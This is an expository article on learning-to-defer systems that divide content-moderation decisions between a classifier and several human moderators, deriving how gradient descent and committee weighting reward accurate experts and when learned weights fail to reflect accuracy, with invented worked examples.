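# How learning-to-defer systems weight several human experts by accuracy, and when the weighting rewards the wrong experts

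## Routing cases between a classifier and several human experts

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies how to divide decisions between a computer model and people. A learning-to-defer system consists of a classifier, which assigns each case to a category, and a deferrer, a rule that decides whether the classifier or a human expert answers each case. When several experts are available, the deferrer must also choose which one to ask, and it learns to do this from their past answers.

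Content moderation is a common example. Platforms receive far more posts than people can read, so software handles most of them and staff handle the rest. A typical method, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024), estimates how harmful a post is and uses fixed thresholds to decide whether to remove it and whether to send it to a reviewer. Meta (2026) plans to divide the work by type, using AI for repetitive reviews of graphic content and for areas such as scams, where offenders keep changing tactics, and leaving the riskiest decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts, to people. A learning-to-defer system would assign each post individually, using records of who was right about similar posts.

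Average accuracy is a poor guide to which cases a classifier should leave to people. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports Meta's statement that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average. The article also reports complaints from Meta employees that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. Both could be true, in which case the software should decide most posts, but people should still get some of the difficult ones in other languages.

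### What the system learns from

Suppose a platform has a classifier and three moderators, Ana, Ben and Carla. For each past post, the training data contain the features *x* (the text, turned into numbers), the true label *y* (offensive or not) and the moderators' answers, *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) uses the same layout for any number *J* of experts and *K* of classes.

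Real records of human labels have gaps. For *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) paid 170 crowdworkers to label 1,471 Twitter posts and treated the labels from an earlier dataset as correct. Each post got about ten answers, so most workers never saw most posts. Individual accuracy averaged 77% and ranged from about 38% to 98%. Of the workers, 92 were more accurate on posts that were not in African-American English, by 8.5 percentage points on average, and 75 were more accurate on posts in that dialect, by 7.1 points.

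Moderators may also know things that the features leave out. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, call this side-information and give privacy as one reason a model might lack it. Keswani and colleagues include an expert's training and background. Ben, for example, may have grown up with a dialect in which a certain insult is a greeting. The deferrer cannot reconstruct his answer from *x* because *x* omits some of the information Ben uses, but it can still learn that he is usually right about posts with similar features. Expert *j*'s conditional accuracy, written αⱼ(*x*), is the probability that the expert is right, given the features.

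### The best possible routing rule

Routing means sending each case to a single decision-maker. Suppose every relevant probability is known. For a case with features *x*, ηₖ(*x*) is the probability that class *k* is the true label, and αⱼ(*x*) is the probability that expert *j* is correct. The classifier's best answer is the most probable class, so its chance of being correct is the largest ηₖ(*x*). To minimize the chance of error, the system compares this with the largest αⱼ(*x*). If the largest αⱼ(*x*) is higher, that expert gets the case; otherwise the classifier answers. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this rule is optimal for one expert, and Verma and colleagues proved it for several. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) restate it in nearly the same form in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*.

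The table below applies the rule to three kinds of post, using invented numbers. The classifier's column gives the probability of its most likely class, and the moderators' columns give their conditional accuracies.

| Kind of post | Classifier | Ana | Ben | Carla | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain insult | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | Classifier |
| Joke in dialect | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Ben |
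| Political sarcasm | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | Ana |

On the joke in dialect, deferring to Ben cuts the chance of a mistake from 26% to 15%. If the three kinds of post are equally common, the rule gets 90% of posts right, compared with about 76% for the classifier alone and about 84% for Ana, the best moderator overall. Ana does worse than the classifier on dialect posts, but a system that ranked moderators by overall accuracy would send those posts to her.

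The comparison can also lead the system to keep a case about which the classifier is very unsure. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, imagine a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor does even worse on that kind, the model should still answer. An older approach, rejection learning, cannot account for this because its classifier incurs a fixed penalty for abstaining, regardless of who takes the case. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) treats that fixed penalty as equivalent to an expert whose accuracy is known and the same on every case, which makes rejection learning a special case of learning to defer.

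Mozannar and Sontag allow for a penalty on each consultation to account for the expert's time. If the penalty for asking Ben is equivalent to 0.15 of a mistake, his score falls from 0.85 to 0.70, and the dialect post stays with the classifier, which scores 0.74.

The "best possible" rule here is the best only among rules that use *x* alone and pick one decision-maker. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a task with two binary features and four classes in which the machine has one feature and the human has the other, so neither can fully recover the label alone. Even an oracle that picks the correct one whenever either is right still makes errors, because on some cases both are wrong and only someone with both features could answer.

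### Committees

Committee weighting combines several answers in a weighted vote. In Keswani and colleagues' framework, the deferrer gives the classifier and each expert a weight between 0 and 1 for each case. If the two possible labels are "offensive" and "not offensive", the system answers "offensive" when the weights of those that chose it add up to more than one half.

A majority vote among several experts can be more accurate than even the best router that sends each case to one expert. In the example of the joke in dialect, if the three moderators make mistakes independently, a simple majority of Ana (0.70), Ben (0.85) and Carla (0.80) is right 88.3% of the time, against 85% for Ben alone. The vote is the better choice where asking three people costs little more than asking one.

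A designer who reads committee weights as a ranking can send cases to a less accurate expert. Suppose the classifier has no weight, Ana has 0.45, and Ben and Carla have 0.30 each. Any two moderators together exceed one half and no single one does, so the committee follows the majority. If Ana and Ben swap weights, the committee still reaches the same verdict on every post. But a router that picks the largest weight sends the case to Ana under the first set of weights and to Ben under the second, and Ana is right 15 percentage points less often than Ben.

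Keswani and colleagues found a related problem in a simulation with 1,000 data points in three clusters. In one cluster, a straight line could separate the labels. In the other two, the features were unrelated to the label, but each of two simulated experts was perfect on one of those clusters and guessed everywhere else. The weighted committee classified every test case correctly. When the researchers instead drew a single member at random, in proportion to the weights, accuracy fell to 0.91. This happened because one of the experts kept some weight in the cluster that the classifier could handle, where that expert was guessing. The weight was too small to change the committee's decision, but the expert was still drawn occasionally.

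Scores that suit routing can also produce an inaccurate committee. Verma and colleagues simulated ten experts on an image-recognition task. When only one or two of them were reliable for a given image, a majority vote among the five with the highest scores stayed below 80% accuracy, since a majority of five needs three correct answers. Letting the number of voters vary with the case raised accuracy to around 90%. Most later work still focuses on routing, though *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) trains systems that can consult several experts on one case.

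### Training the two parts together

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so the system has to estimate what it needs from data, usually by gradient descent. This method starts from rough parameter values and makes small changes, often many thousands of them, each calculated to lower a measure of error called the loss.

The natural loss is the number of wrong final answers, but gradient descent cannot minimize it because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Designers therefore use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. With two labels, raising that probability from 0.51 to 0.90 leaves the error count at zero but steadily lowers the logarithmic loss from about 0.67 to 0.11. Keswani and colleagues proved that gradient steps on a loss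 of this family favour experts who answer correctly.

A surrogate loss is useful only if minimising it leads to good decisions. It is consistent if its exact minimiser, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, makes the best possible deferral decisions, those of the rule above. Mao (2025) points out in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* that consistency offers no guarantee when the family of models is restricted or the minimiser is only approximate, and both limits apply to every trained system. Montreuil and colleagues add that consistency guarantees nothing about what happens during training, such as whether the updates lower the score of an expert who was right.

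Restricted models are also why the classifier and deferrer are trained together. Mozannar and Sontag describe data from two groups that no single straight line can classify, and an expert who is perfect on the larger group. A straight-line classifier trained on its own is fitted to both groups and probably separates the classes in neither. If it is trained jointly with the deferrer, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one. On the three clusters of Keswani and colleagues, a classifier trained on all three got about 67% right, while the jointly trained committee got 100%.

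In 1957, C. K. Chow studied classifiers that may decline to answer. Madras and colleagues later introduced learning to defer in its modern form, with a loss that depends on how well the person receiving the case performs. Mozannar and Sontag supplied the first consistent surrogate loss for more than two classes, but only for one expert. In 2021, Keswani and colleagues extended joint training to several experts, using committees. Verma and colleagues then gave the first consistent losses for routing among several experts. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick observe in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) that most of this work assumes each expert's reliability stays fixed over time.

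### Three meanings of "confidence"

The word "confidence" can refer to three different quantities in such a system, and they need not agree.

An expert can state how confident they are in an answer. For example, Ben might mark a post as offensive and add that he is 95% sure. Madras and colleagues model their human decision-maker as someone who gives such a probability. In the set-ups of Keswani and colleagues and Verma and colleagues, experts give only labels, so a moderator's confidence can't enter the training data directly, and only the record of right and wrong answers can change the weights.

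The deferrer also gives each expert a score, which may be a committee weight, a raw routing score or an estimate of conditional accuracy. Raw scores of 2.1 for Ben and 1.4 for Carla rank Ben first but don't show how often either is right. An accuracy estimate does give a frequency, which can be checked. The estimate is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that Ben is right on 70% of the posts where the system puts his accuracy at 70%. Montreuil and colleagues stress that these estimates need not add up to one across experts, because several people can be right about the same post. On the joke in dialect, the three accuracies sum to 2.35, whereas the classifier's probabilities for "offensive" and "not offensive" must sum to one.

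The probability that the classifier assigns to its own answer can also be badly calibrated. Suppose it assigns 0.90 on dialect jokes but is right about only 74% of them. Because 0.90 is higher than Ben's 0.85, the system uses the classifier's answer instead of sending the post to Ben. The system's estimate of Ben's accuracy is exactly right, but it still gets 26% of these posts wrong, while Ben would have gotten 15% wrong.

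## How gradient descent raises the weight of experts who answer correctly

Keswani and colleagues train their committee by gradient descent, and their Theorem 2.3 gives the direction and relative size of each step. They conclude that gradient descent "moves in a direction that rewards more accurate experts". This is true of relative weights, because whenever one moderator is right about a post and another is wrong, the step raises the first one's weight relative to the second's. But a moderator can answer correctly without any change in their own weight.

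### From votes to a prediction

Suppose there are two labels, with "offensive" coded as 1 and "not offensive" as 0. Each moderator's answer is then a vote vᵢ of 0 or 1. The classifier joins the committee as one more member, and its vote is the probability it gives to "offensive", so it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For a post with features *x*, the deferrer gives each of the n members a weight Dᵢ between 0 and 1. The total weight behind "offensive" is

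S = D₁v₁ + D₂v₂ + … + Dₙvₙ

and the committee's probability that the post is offensive is

Ŷ = σ(S), where σ(S) = e^S / (e^S + e^(1−S)).

When S is exactly one half, Ŷ is 0.5, so the committee answers "offensive" once the weight behind that answer passes one half. Verma and colleagues class this as a mixture-of-experts model rather than standard learning to defer, because any subset of the experts and the classifier can make the decision.

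Dividing the top and bottom of σ by e^S turns it into 1/(1 + e^(1−2S)), the ordinary logistic function of 2S − 1. The model is therefore a logistic regression with the votes as inputs. The log-odds of "offensive" are −1 + 2D₁v₁ + 2D₂v₂ and so on, so each vote has the coefficient 2Dᵢ and the intercept stays at −1. An ordinary logistic regression would also learn the intercept and allow negative coefficients. Here the weights cannot go below zero, so the system cannot reverse the answers of a moderator who is reliably wrong and can at best ignore that moderator.

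The fixed intercept also sets a minimum for Ŷ. If nobody votes "offensive", S is zero and the committee still gives that label a probability of 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. Its final answer is still "not offensive", but the 27% should not be read as a calibrated probability.

### The combined loss

Training minimizes the average over past posts of

L = α₁ · (the classifier's own loss) − α₂ · [Y log Ŷ + (1 − Y) log(1 − Ŷ)].

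Y is the true label, and the bracket is the logarithm of the probability the committee gave that label. The constants α₁ and α₂ set how much each part counts. They are unrelated to the conditional accuracies αⱼ(*x*), which use the same letter.

Both parts still train when α₁ is zero, because the classifier's output feeds into Ŷ. But the correction that the classifier gets from the committee's loss is proportional to its own weight, so for the same error, a weight of 0.1 gives a tenth of the correction that a weight of 1 would. Keswani and colleagues warn that an untrained classifier is almost guessing, so the deferrer gives it a low weight and training it can be slow. To give the classifier a head start, they propose α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 1 − t^(−c), where t counts the training steps and c is a positive constant. With c = 0.5, α₂ is zero at the first step, 0.5 at the fourth and 0.9 at the hundredth.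 Too long a head start is also a problem, because the classifier is then trained to fit posts that it should leave to people. They also suggest setting α₂ to 1 on posts that the classifier gets wrong and to 0 on the rest, so that the deferrer learns only from the classifier's mistakes.

Training uses projected gradient descent. Each step adjusts the classifier and the experts' weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then sets any weight below 0 to 0 and any weight above 1 to 1. For example, a step of +0.09 would take a weight of 0.97 to 1.06, so the weight is set to 1.

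### Deriving the update

The derivation needs only the committee's part of the loss, for a single post.

1. By the definition of σ, log Ŷ = S − log(e^S + e^(1−S)), and log(1 − Ŷ) = 1 − S − log(e^S + e^(1−S)).
2. The slope of the shared last logarithm with respect to S is (e^S − e^(1−S)) / (e^S + e^(1−S)). This equals Ŷ − (1 − Ŷ), or 2Ŷ − 1.
3. The slope of log Ŷ is therefore 1 − (2Ŷ − 1) = 2(1 − Ŷ), and the slope of log(1 − Ŷ) is −1 − (2Ŷ − 1) = −2Ŷ.
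4. The first slope applies when Y = 1 and the second when Y = 0. A single expression, 2(Y − Ŷ), covers both.
5. Raising Dᵢ by a small amount raises S by vᵢ times that amount, so the downhill direction for expert i's weight is

gᵢ = 2α₂ (Y − Ŷ) vᵢ.

The weight changes by gᵢ times the step size η. Keswani and colleagues write the same result as three cases. An expert who votes 1 on an offensive post gets a positive step proportional to e^(1−S), an expert who votes 1 on a harmless post gets a negative step proportional to e^S, and every other expert gets a step of zero. The two exponentials are the numerators of 1 − Ŷ and Ŷ, respectively.

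"Everyone else" means every moderator who voted 0. These moderators gain no weight for correctly calling a post harmless and lose none for missing an insult.

The comparison between experts still works. Let cᵢ be 1 if expert i is right about the post and 0 if not. On an offensive post cᵢ is the same as vᵢ, and on a harmless one it is 1 − vᵢ. The difference vᵢ − vⱼ therefore equals cᵢ − cⱼ on offensive posts and its negative on harmless ones. The residual Y − Ŷ changes sign in the same way, being positive on offensive posts and negative on harmless ones. Multiplied together, the two signs cancel:

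gᵢ − gⱼ = 2α₂ |Y − Ŷ| (cᵢ − cⱼ).

The gap between the two experts' weights changes only when one is right and the other is wrong. It then shifts in favour of the correct expert by an amount that depends on the size of the residual. The formula also applies to the classifier if its c is the probability it gave to the true label.

### Two posts, worked through

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each start with a weight of 0.30, the classifier has no weight, α₂ is 1 and the step size is 0.1. These numbers are invented. The first post is an insult, which Ana misses. The second is a greeting in dialect, which Ana and Carla both mistake for an insult.

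| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Ŷ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | | |
| Vote on post 1 (Y = 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | +0.45 |
| Weight after post 1 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.39 | | |
| Vote on post 2 (Y = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.59 | −0.59 |
| Weight after post 2 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.27 | | |

On the first post, S is 0.60 and the residual is 0.45, so Ben and Carla each gain 2 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09, while Ana's weight stays at 0.30 despite her mistake. On the second post, the committee gets the answer wrong. Ana and Carla each lose about 0.12, and the weight of Ben, the only one who was right, doesn't change. After two posts, the experts with more correct answers have higher weights, even though Ana's first mistake and Ben's second correct answer didn't change their own weights.

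Theorem 2.3 assumes that training can adjust the weights for a post freely. A real deferrer computes them from parameters that all posts share, so a training step on one greeting also shifts the weights on similar posts. The deferrer needs this sharing to handle posts it has never seen, but it also means that the change in Ben's weight on a given post depends on both the formula above and training steps on other posts.

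### Accuracy weighted by the residual

Averaged over many posts of the same kind, the gap between two experts grows at a rate of 2α₂ times the average of |Y − Ŷ|(cᵢ − cⱼ). Gradient descent therefore weights each post by the residual |Y − Ŷ|, the distance between the committee's probability and the truth, whereas a plain comparison of accuracy would average cᵢ − cⱼ alone. One correct answer where the residual is 0.6 counts for as much as six where it is 0.1.

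This weighting makes sense because another correct vote adds little when the committee already gives the right answer with near certainty, while a moderator who is right where the others fail helps the group more. As a result, the weights may not rank the experts by how often they are right.

The residual also depends on the label, because Ŷ cannot fall below 27%. On a harmless post, the residual is at least 0.27, however good the weights are. On an offensive post, it can shrink almost to zero, since three moderators with weights of 1 who all vote "offensive" bring Ŷ to 99.3%. Harmless posts on which moderators disagree can therefore keep changing the weights after the residuals on offensive posts are close to zero.

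Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, changed the set-up so that the weights must add up to 1. They describe the update as a reward for every expert who is right and a penalty for every expert who is wrong. The 2021 formula does not do this on its own, but the new constraint supplies what is missing. To keep the sum at 1, the projection subtracts the average step from everyone's step (as long as no weight hits zero), and expert i's step becomes

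2α₂ |Y − Ŷ| (cᵢ − c̄),

where c̄ is the average of c over the committee. Anyone who is right now gains weight and anyone who is wrong loses it, unless all of them are right or all are wrong. If the three moderators start at one third each, the insult that Ana misses takes her from 0.333 to 0.278 and moves Ben and Carla up to 0.361.

The constraint also explains the odd form of σ. If the weights add up to 1 and every vote is 0 or 1, then 1 − S is the total weight behind "not offensive", and σ compares it with S, the total weight behind "offensive". Without the constraint, σ would treat the two labels differently, and a platform that coded "offensive" as 0 would train different weights from the same records.

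### More than two labels

With more than two labels, the committee adds up the weights of the experts who chose each label and converts the totals into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to each total and divides by the sum of the results. Keswani and colleagues state that each gradient step still rewards correct experts. A derivation like the earlier one shows that the weight of an expert who chose the true label rises by α₂ times one minus the probability the committee gave that label, while the weight of an expert who chose a wrong label k falls by α₂ times the probability the committee gave k. No expert's weight stays unchanged merely because of how the labels are coded.

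Suppose a post is hate speech, and the committee gives 0.2 to "hate speech", 0.5 to "offensive" and 0.3 to "neither". With α₂ at 1, the step is +0.8 for a moderator who said "hate speech", −0.5 for one who said "offensive" and −0.3 for one who said "neither". A correct expert always gains weight relative to an incorrect one. But when two experts give different wrong answers, the one who chose the committee's highest-scoring label loses more. With three or more labels, the weights therefore depend on which mistakes experts make as well as how many.

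### Does training find the best weights?

The update gives only the direction in which the weights move. To show where they end up, Keswani and colleagues rely on convexity. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Such a function has no dips in which gradient descent could get stuck above the minimum. According to their Proposition 2.2, the loss is "convex in F and D", where F is the classifier and D the deferrer, if the classifier's own loss is convex.

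Their proof shows that the loss is convex in the weights for a fixed classifier, and convex in the classifier's output for fixed weights. This does not imply that the loss is convex in both together, because S contains the product of the classifier's output and the classifier's weight. *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) uses such a product, x times y, as its example of a function that is convex in each variable separately but not jointly.

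One example shows that this loss is not jointly convex in the classifier's weight and output. It uses one offensive post, α₁ = 0, α₂ = 1 and a committee in which only the classifier has any weight. The loss is 1.31 when the classifier's weight and output are both 0, and 0.31 when both are 1. If the loss were jointly convex, it would be at most the average of these, 0.81, when both are 0.5, but it is 0.97. The gradient is also zero where both are 0, so gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves, although the loss is about four times as high as when both are 1.

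Adding the classifier's own loss does not, in general, make the combined loss jointly convex. Joint convexity still fails on a harmless post where the classifier's output is close to zero, however large α₁ is. Even the separate convexity result applies to the classifier's output, not to the parameters that produce it. A loss that is convex in a neural network's output is usually not convex in its parameters, and Keswani and colleagues used two-layer networks for both the classifier and the deferrer in their simulation with biased moderators.

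This matters for their convergence bound. It assumes that α₁ and α₂ are constant, that the slope of the classifier's loss changes at a rate of at most ℓ, and that training starts within a distance δ of the best classifier. With a step size proportional to 1/(ℓ + n), projected gradient descent is then supposed to come within ε of the lowest possible loss after a number of steps of the order of

(ℓ + n)(δ² + n) / ε.

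By this formula, halving the permitted gap doubles the number of steps, and a larger committee needs more steps. But the proof relies on a standard theorem about convex functions, and the loss isn't convex in the classifier and the weights together, so the proof doesn't establish that training reaches the best combination of the two. Even if the loss were convex, the theorem wouldn't cover the head start, because α₂ changes during it.

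A narrower guarantee holds when the classifier is already trained and stays fixed, and the weights can move freely. The problem is then convex, and the same standard theorem guarantees near-optimal weights after on the order of n²/ε steps. Joint training has no comparable guarantee. Its loss is biconvex, and *Disciplined Biconvex Programming* (2025) reports that very little can be said in general about such problems, even about whether a solution is locally optimal. Joint training may still work well, but this has to be tested by experiment, as it is for most neural networks, which are also trained without such guarantees.

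### The three-cluster simulation

Keswani and colleagues' cleanest test is a simulation with three clusters of data. The classifier can label the first cluster well. In each of the other two, the labels are assigned by coin flip, and only one specialist knows them. They trained the system on 80% of the 1,000 points for 3,000 steps of size 0.05 and tested it on the rest. They set α₁ = 0, so the classifier learned only through the committee's loss.

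The update formula can raise a specialist's weight and return a guesser's to zero. In one of the coin-flip clusters, if we ignore the classifier and start both experts' weights at zero, Ŷ is 0.27 for every point. The specialist's average step, before multiplying by the step size, is +0.73, and the guesser's is +0.23. The guesser gains weight at first because the committee initially gives label 1 too low a probability, and any vote for 1 raises it. But the specialist gains weight faster. Once the specialist's weight reaches 1, the guesser's false votes for 1 do more harm than its true ones do good. Its average step is then negative for any weight above zero, so its weight falls back to zero.

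The trained committee came close to this pattern, with the right specialist carrying the highest weight throughout each coin-flip cluster.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Jointly trained committee | 1.0 |
| Same committee, one member drawn at random by weight | 0.91 |
| CrowdSelect | about 0.83 |
| Li and Liu's method | 0.67 |
| Classifier alone | about 0.67 |

The two methods in the middle of the table come from research on crowdsourcing, and both treated a classifier trained beforehand as one more worker. Li and Liu's method describes each worker by a single reliability score. That score does not distinguish the three members here, because an expert who is perfect on a third of the points and guesses on the rest is right two thirds of the time overall, and so is the classifier. A plain majority vote among them would be right about 75% of the time. CrowdSelect uses a separate model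 of each worker's errors. Keswani and colleagues built these models by training a small neural network per worker to predict whether that worker would be right. They attribute CrowdSelect's remaining errors to training the models independently, which prevented the method from dividing the points cleanly among the members.

The simulation is good evidence that the weights can learn which experts are accurate on which clusters, but weaker evidence for training the classifier and the deferrer together. Keswani and colleagues expected a linear classifier trained in advance to be inaccurate on every cluster, but they describe the one they tested as accurate on the first cluster and random on the other two, which gives 67% accuracy overall. A good deferrer added afterwards could also have reached 100% by combining that classifier with the two specialists. The gap between 67% and 100% therefore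 reflects the experts' knowledge, and the experiment has no run in which the same deferrer was trained on top of a finished classifier.

The drop to 0.91 came from stray weight on the specialist whose cluster lies next to the classifier's. The deferrer may have extended some of that specialist's weight into the classifier's cluster, though the paper doesn't test this. Keswani and colleagues say that adding a cost for consulting experts would prevent the stray weight. They add λ times each human's cost times their weight to the loss, which subtracts a fixed amount from that person's step on every post, including those where they voted 0. In a later simulation they used λ = 0.05 and a cost of 1. With these values, a guesser whose average step is near zero steadily loses weight, while a specialist whose steps average well above 0.05 is barely affected.

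### Multiplicative weights

Computer scientists had a method for learning whom to trust long before learning to defer. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, survey its many versions. The simplest gives every expert a weight of 1, follows the weighted majority, and after each round multiplies the weight of everyone who was wrong by 1 − η, where η is at most one half. For any expert i who makes mᵢ mistakes, the number of mistakes M that the majority makes satisfies

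M ≤ 2(1 + η)mᵢ + (2 ln n)/η.

With three experts, η = 0.1 and a best expert who makes 50 mistakes, the weighted majority vote makes at most 131 mistakes. Choosing one expert at random, with probability proportional to weight, removes the factor of 2 from the bound, so the expected number of mistakes is at most 66. The bound holds without convexity and for any order of cases, even one chosen by an adversary.

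In their 2022 paper, Keswani and colleagues point out that multiplicative weights, after rescaling, also raises the weights of correct experts and lowers those of incorrect ones. They note that, unlike a deferrer, it has no classifier to train and keeps one weight per expert for all cases instead of computing new weights for each. On the three clusters, it would have the same problem as Li and Liu's method, since all the members have about the same overall record.

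The form of multiplicative weights above also needs every expert's answer to every case, which is expensive when the experts are people. The framework of Keswani and colleagues can train on records with missing answers, but it still needs the true label of each past post. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, use gradient steps in a setting where the system is told only whether the decision-maker it chose was right. The system must sometimes choose at random, because otherwise it would get no feedback on the others. Under certain assumptions, including scores that are linear in the features, they prove that the total excess loss over the best fixed rule grows no faster than T^(2/3) after T cases. The average excess per case therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly, since cutting the bound on it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many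 cases.

In the multiplicative method, an expert who has made m mistakes has a weight of (1 − η)^m regardless of what the committee predicted, so a larger weight always means fewer mistakes. With gradient descent, a larger weight doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes, because the update multiplies each difference in correctness by the committee's residual on that case.

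## When a larger weight does and does not mean higher accuracy

When experts choose between two labels, make their mistakes independently, and are each as accurate on one label as on the other, the best weight for an expert is the natural logarithm of the odds of being right. For an expert who is right with probability p, this is log(p/(1 − p)). This weight rises with p, so a larger weight always means a more accurate expert. In a trained committee, a less accurate expert can have a larger weight than a more accurate one, sometimes only early in training and sometimes permanently.

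### Log-odds weights

The formula comes from comparing how probable the votes are under each label. On the joke in dialect, Ana is right with probability 0.70, Ben with 0.85 and Carla with 0.80. Suppose Ana and Carla call a post of this kind offensive and Ben does not. If the post is offensive, these votes have a probability of 0.70 × 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.084. If it is harmless, the probability is 0.30 × 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.051. When both labels are equally common, the odds that the post is offensive are 0.084 to 0.051, or about 1.65 to 1.

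Each moderator contributes one factor to these odds: 0.70/0.30 for Ana, 0.80/0.20 for Carla and 0.15/0.85 for Ben. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, 0.85 + 1.39 − 1.73 = 0.50. In general, an expert who votes "offensive" adds log(p/(1 − p)) to the log-odds, and one who votes "not offensive" subtracts it. The label with more total weight is more probable, and no rule is more accurate than choosing the more probable label for every pattern of votes.

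| Accuracy p | Odds of being right | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |

An expert who is right 90% of the time outweighs five experts combined who are each right 60% of the time. An expert who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

Nitzan and Paroush (1982) published the result in economics in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. Shapley and Grofman (1984) report in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* that Shapley had found it separately, and that the same mathematics was already known in pattern recognition and automata theory. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) write in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* that the result assumes independent experts and equally likely labels, and that only the independence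 assumption is truly restrictive. If one label is more common, the rule just adds a constant to the log-odds.

The best weight for an expert depends only on that expert's accuracy, but many other sets of weights lead to the same decisions. Shapley and Grofman describe a group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, one of the best members alone 90%, and the log-odds weights 92.7%. Weights of 0.26 for the two best members and 0.16 for the others work equally well, as do 0.47 and 0.02, because in each case the two best members decide when they agree and the other three break ties. The number of wrong decisions therefore can't determine the weights. Training on a logarithmic loss narrows the choice, because that loss also depends on the probability the committee assigns to each label.

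With K labels instead of two, a proof in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) implies a weight of log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)), if an expert's wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong labels. With three labels, a moderator who is right half the time gets a positive weight, 0.69, because guessing would be right only a third of the time.

### Conditions for reading weights as accuracy

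In a committee trained by gradient descent, a larger weight is a reliable sign of higher accuracy under these conditions:

1. The training labels are the true ones.
2. Each expert is about as accurate on offensive posts as on harmless ones.
3. The experts' mistakes are independent of one another.
4. The deferrer can vary an expert's weight from one kind of post to another.
5. Training has lasted long enough for the weights to settle.

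If the more accurate of two such experts had the smaller weight, swapping their weights would lower the loss. The more accurate expert therefore cannot end up with the smaller weight, though the two weights can be equal.

Keswani and colleagues plotted weights against accuracies for 20 simulated moderators in one run, and the two followed a similar pattern. But the simulation was a favourable case. Each moderator was right with a fixed probability for each dialect, whatever the true label, and the system trained on labels that the simulation treated as true. During training, the researchers also left out each moderator's vote at random a fifth of the time to spread the work, since the most accurate moderator could otherwise dominate on every post. The plot therefore doesn't show whether the pattern would hold among people who share habits or err mostly in one direction.

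### The cap and the fixed intercept

Even when every condition holds, the 2021 committee cannot always use the log-odds weights, because its weight Dᵢ cannot exceed 1. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives the ideal coefficient for votes coded as 0 and 1 as 2 log(p/(1 − p)). The committee's coefficient is 2Dᵢ, so the ideal Dᵢ is the log-odds weight, which reaches 1 for an expert who is right 73.1% of the time. The crowdworkers whom Keswani and colleagues recruited averaged 77%, and the ideal weight at that accuracy is 1.21.

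The committee also fixes the intercept at −1. When the labels are equally common, the intercept should be minus the sum of all the log-odds weights. That equals −1 only if the weights sum to 1, as they would for three independent experts who are each right about 58% of the time. For a stronger committee, an intercept of −1 is too high and makes false alarms too likely.

Suppose one independent expert is right 99% of the time and another 90%, and the labels are balanced. Their ideal weights are 4.60 and 2.20. Within the permitted range, weights of 1 and about 0.80 minimize the loss. The better expert still gets the larger weight, but it is only 1.25 times the other's instead of about twice. Because both weights exceed one half, the committee calls a post offensive whenever either expert does. The committee is right 94.5% of the time, which is less often than the better expert alone.

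The formula that Keswani and colleagues use for three or more labels has no fixed intercept, and a designer could also apply it to two labels. In this example, both experts' weights would then reach the cap of 1, so they would no longer show which expert is better. The committee would have no basis for choosing between the experts when they disagree.

### Experts who make different kinds of mistake

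Early in training, a less accurate expert can have the larger weight because the initial residuals favour experts who flag many posts. Suppose half of all posts are offensive and two moderators, Dana and Eli, start with weights of zero. Dana flags 90% of the offensive posts and 50% of the harmless ones, while Eli flags 60% of the offensive posts and 5% of the harmless ones. Their mistakes are independent given the true label.

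The committee's probability starts at 27%, so the residual is 0.73 on an offensive post and −0.27 on a harmless one. A correct flag therefore adds nearly three times as much weight as a false alarm removes. Half of the posts are offensive and Dana flags 90% of those, so her average gain is 0.5 × 0.73 × 0.90 = 0.329. The other figures are calculated the same way, and all of them omit the common factor 2α₂.

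| | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 77.5% |
| Average gain from offensive posts | 0.329 | 0.219 |
| Average loss from harmless posts | 0.067 | 0.007 |
| First average update | 0.262 | 0.213 |
| Final weight | 0.47 | 1 |

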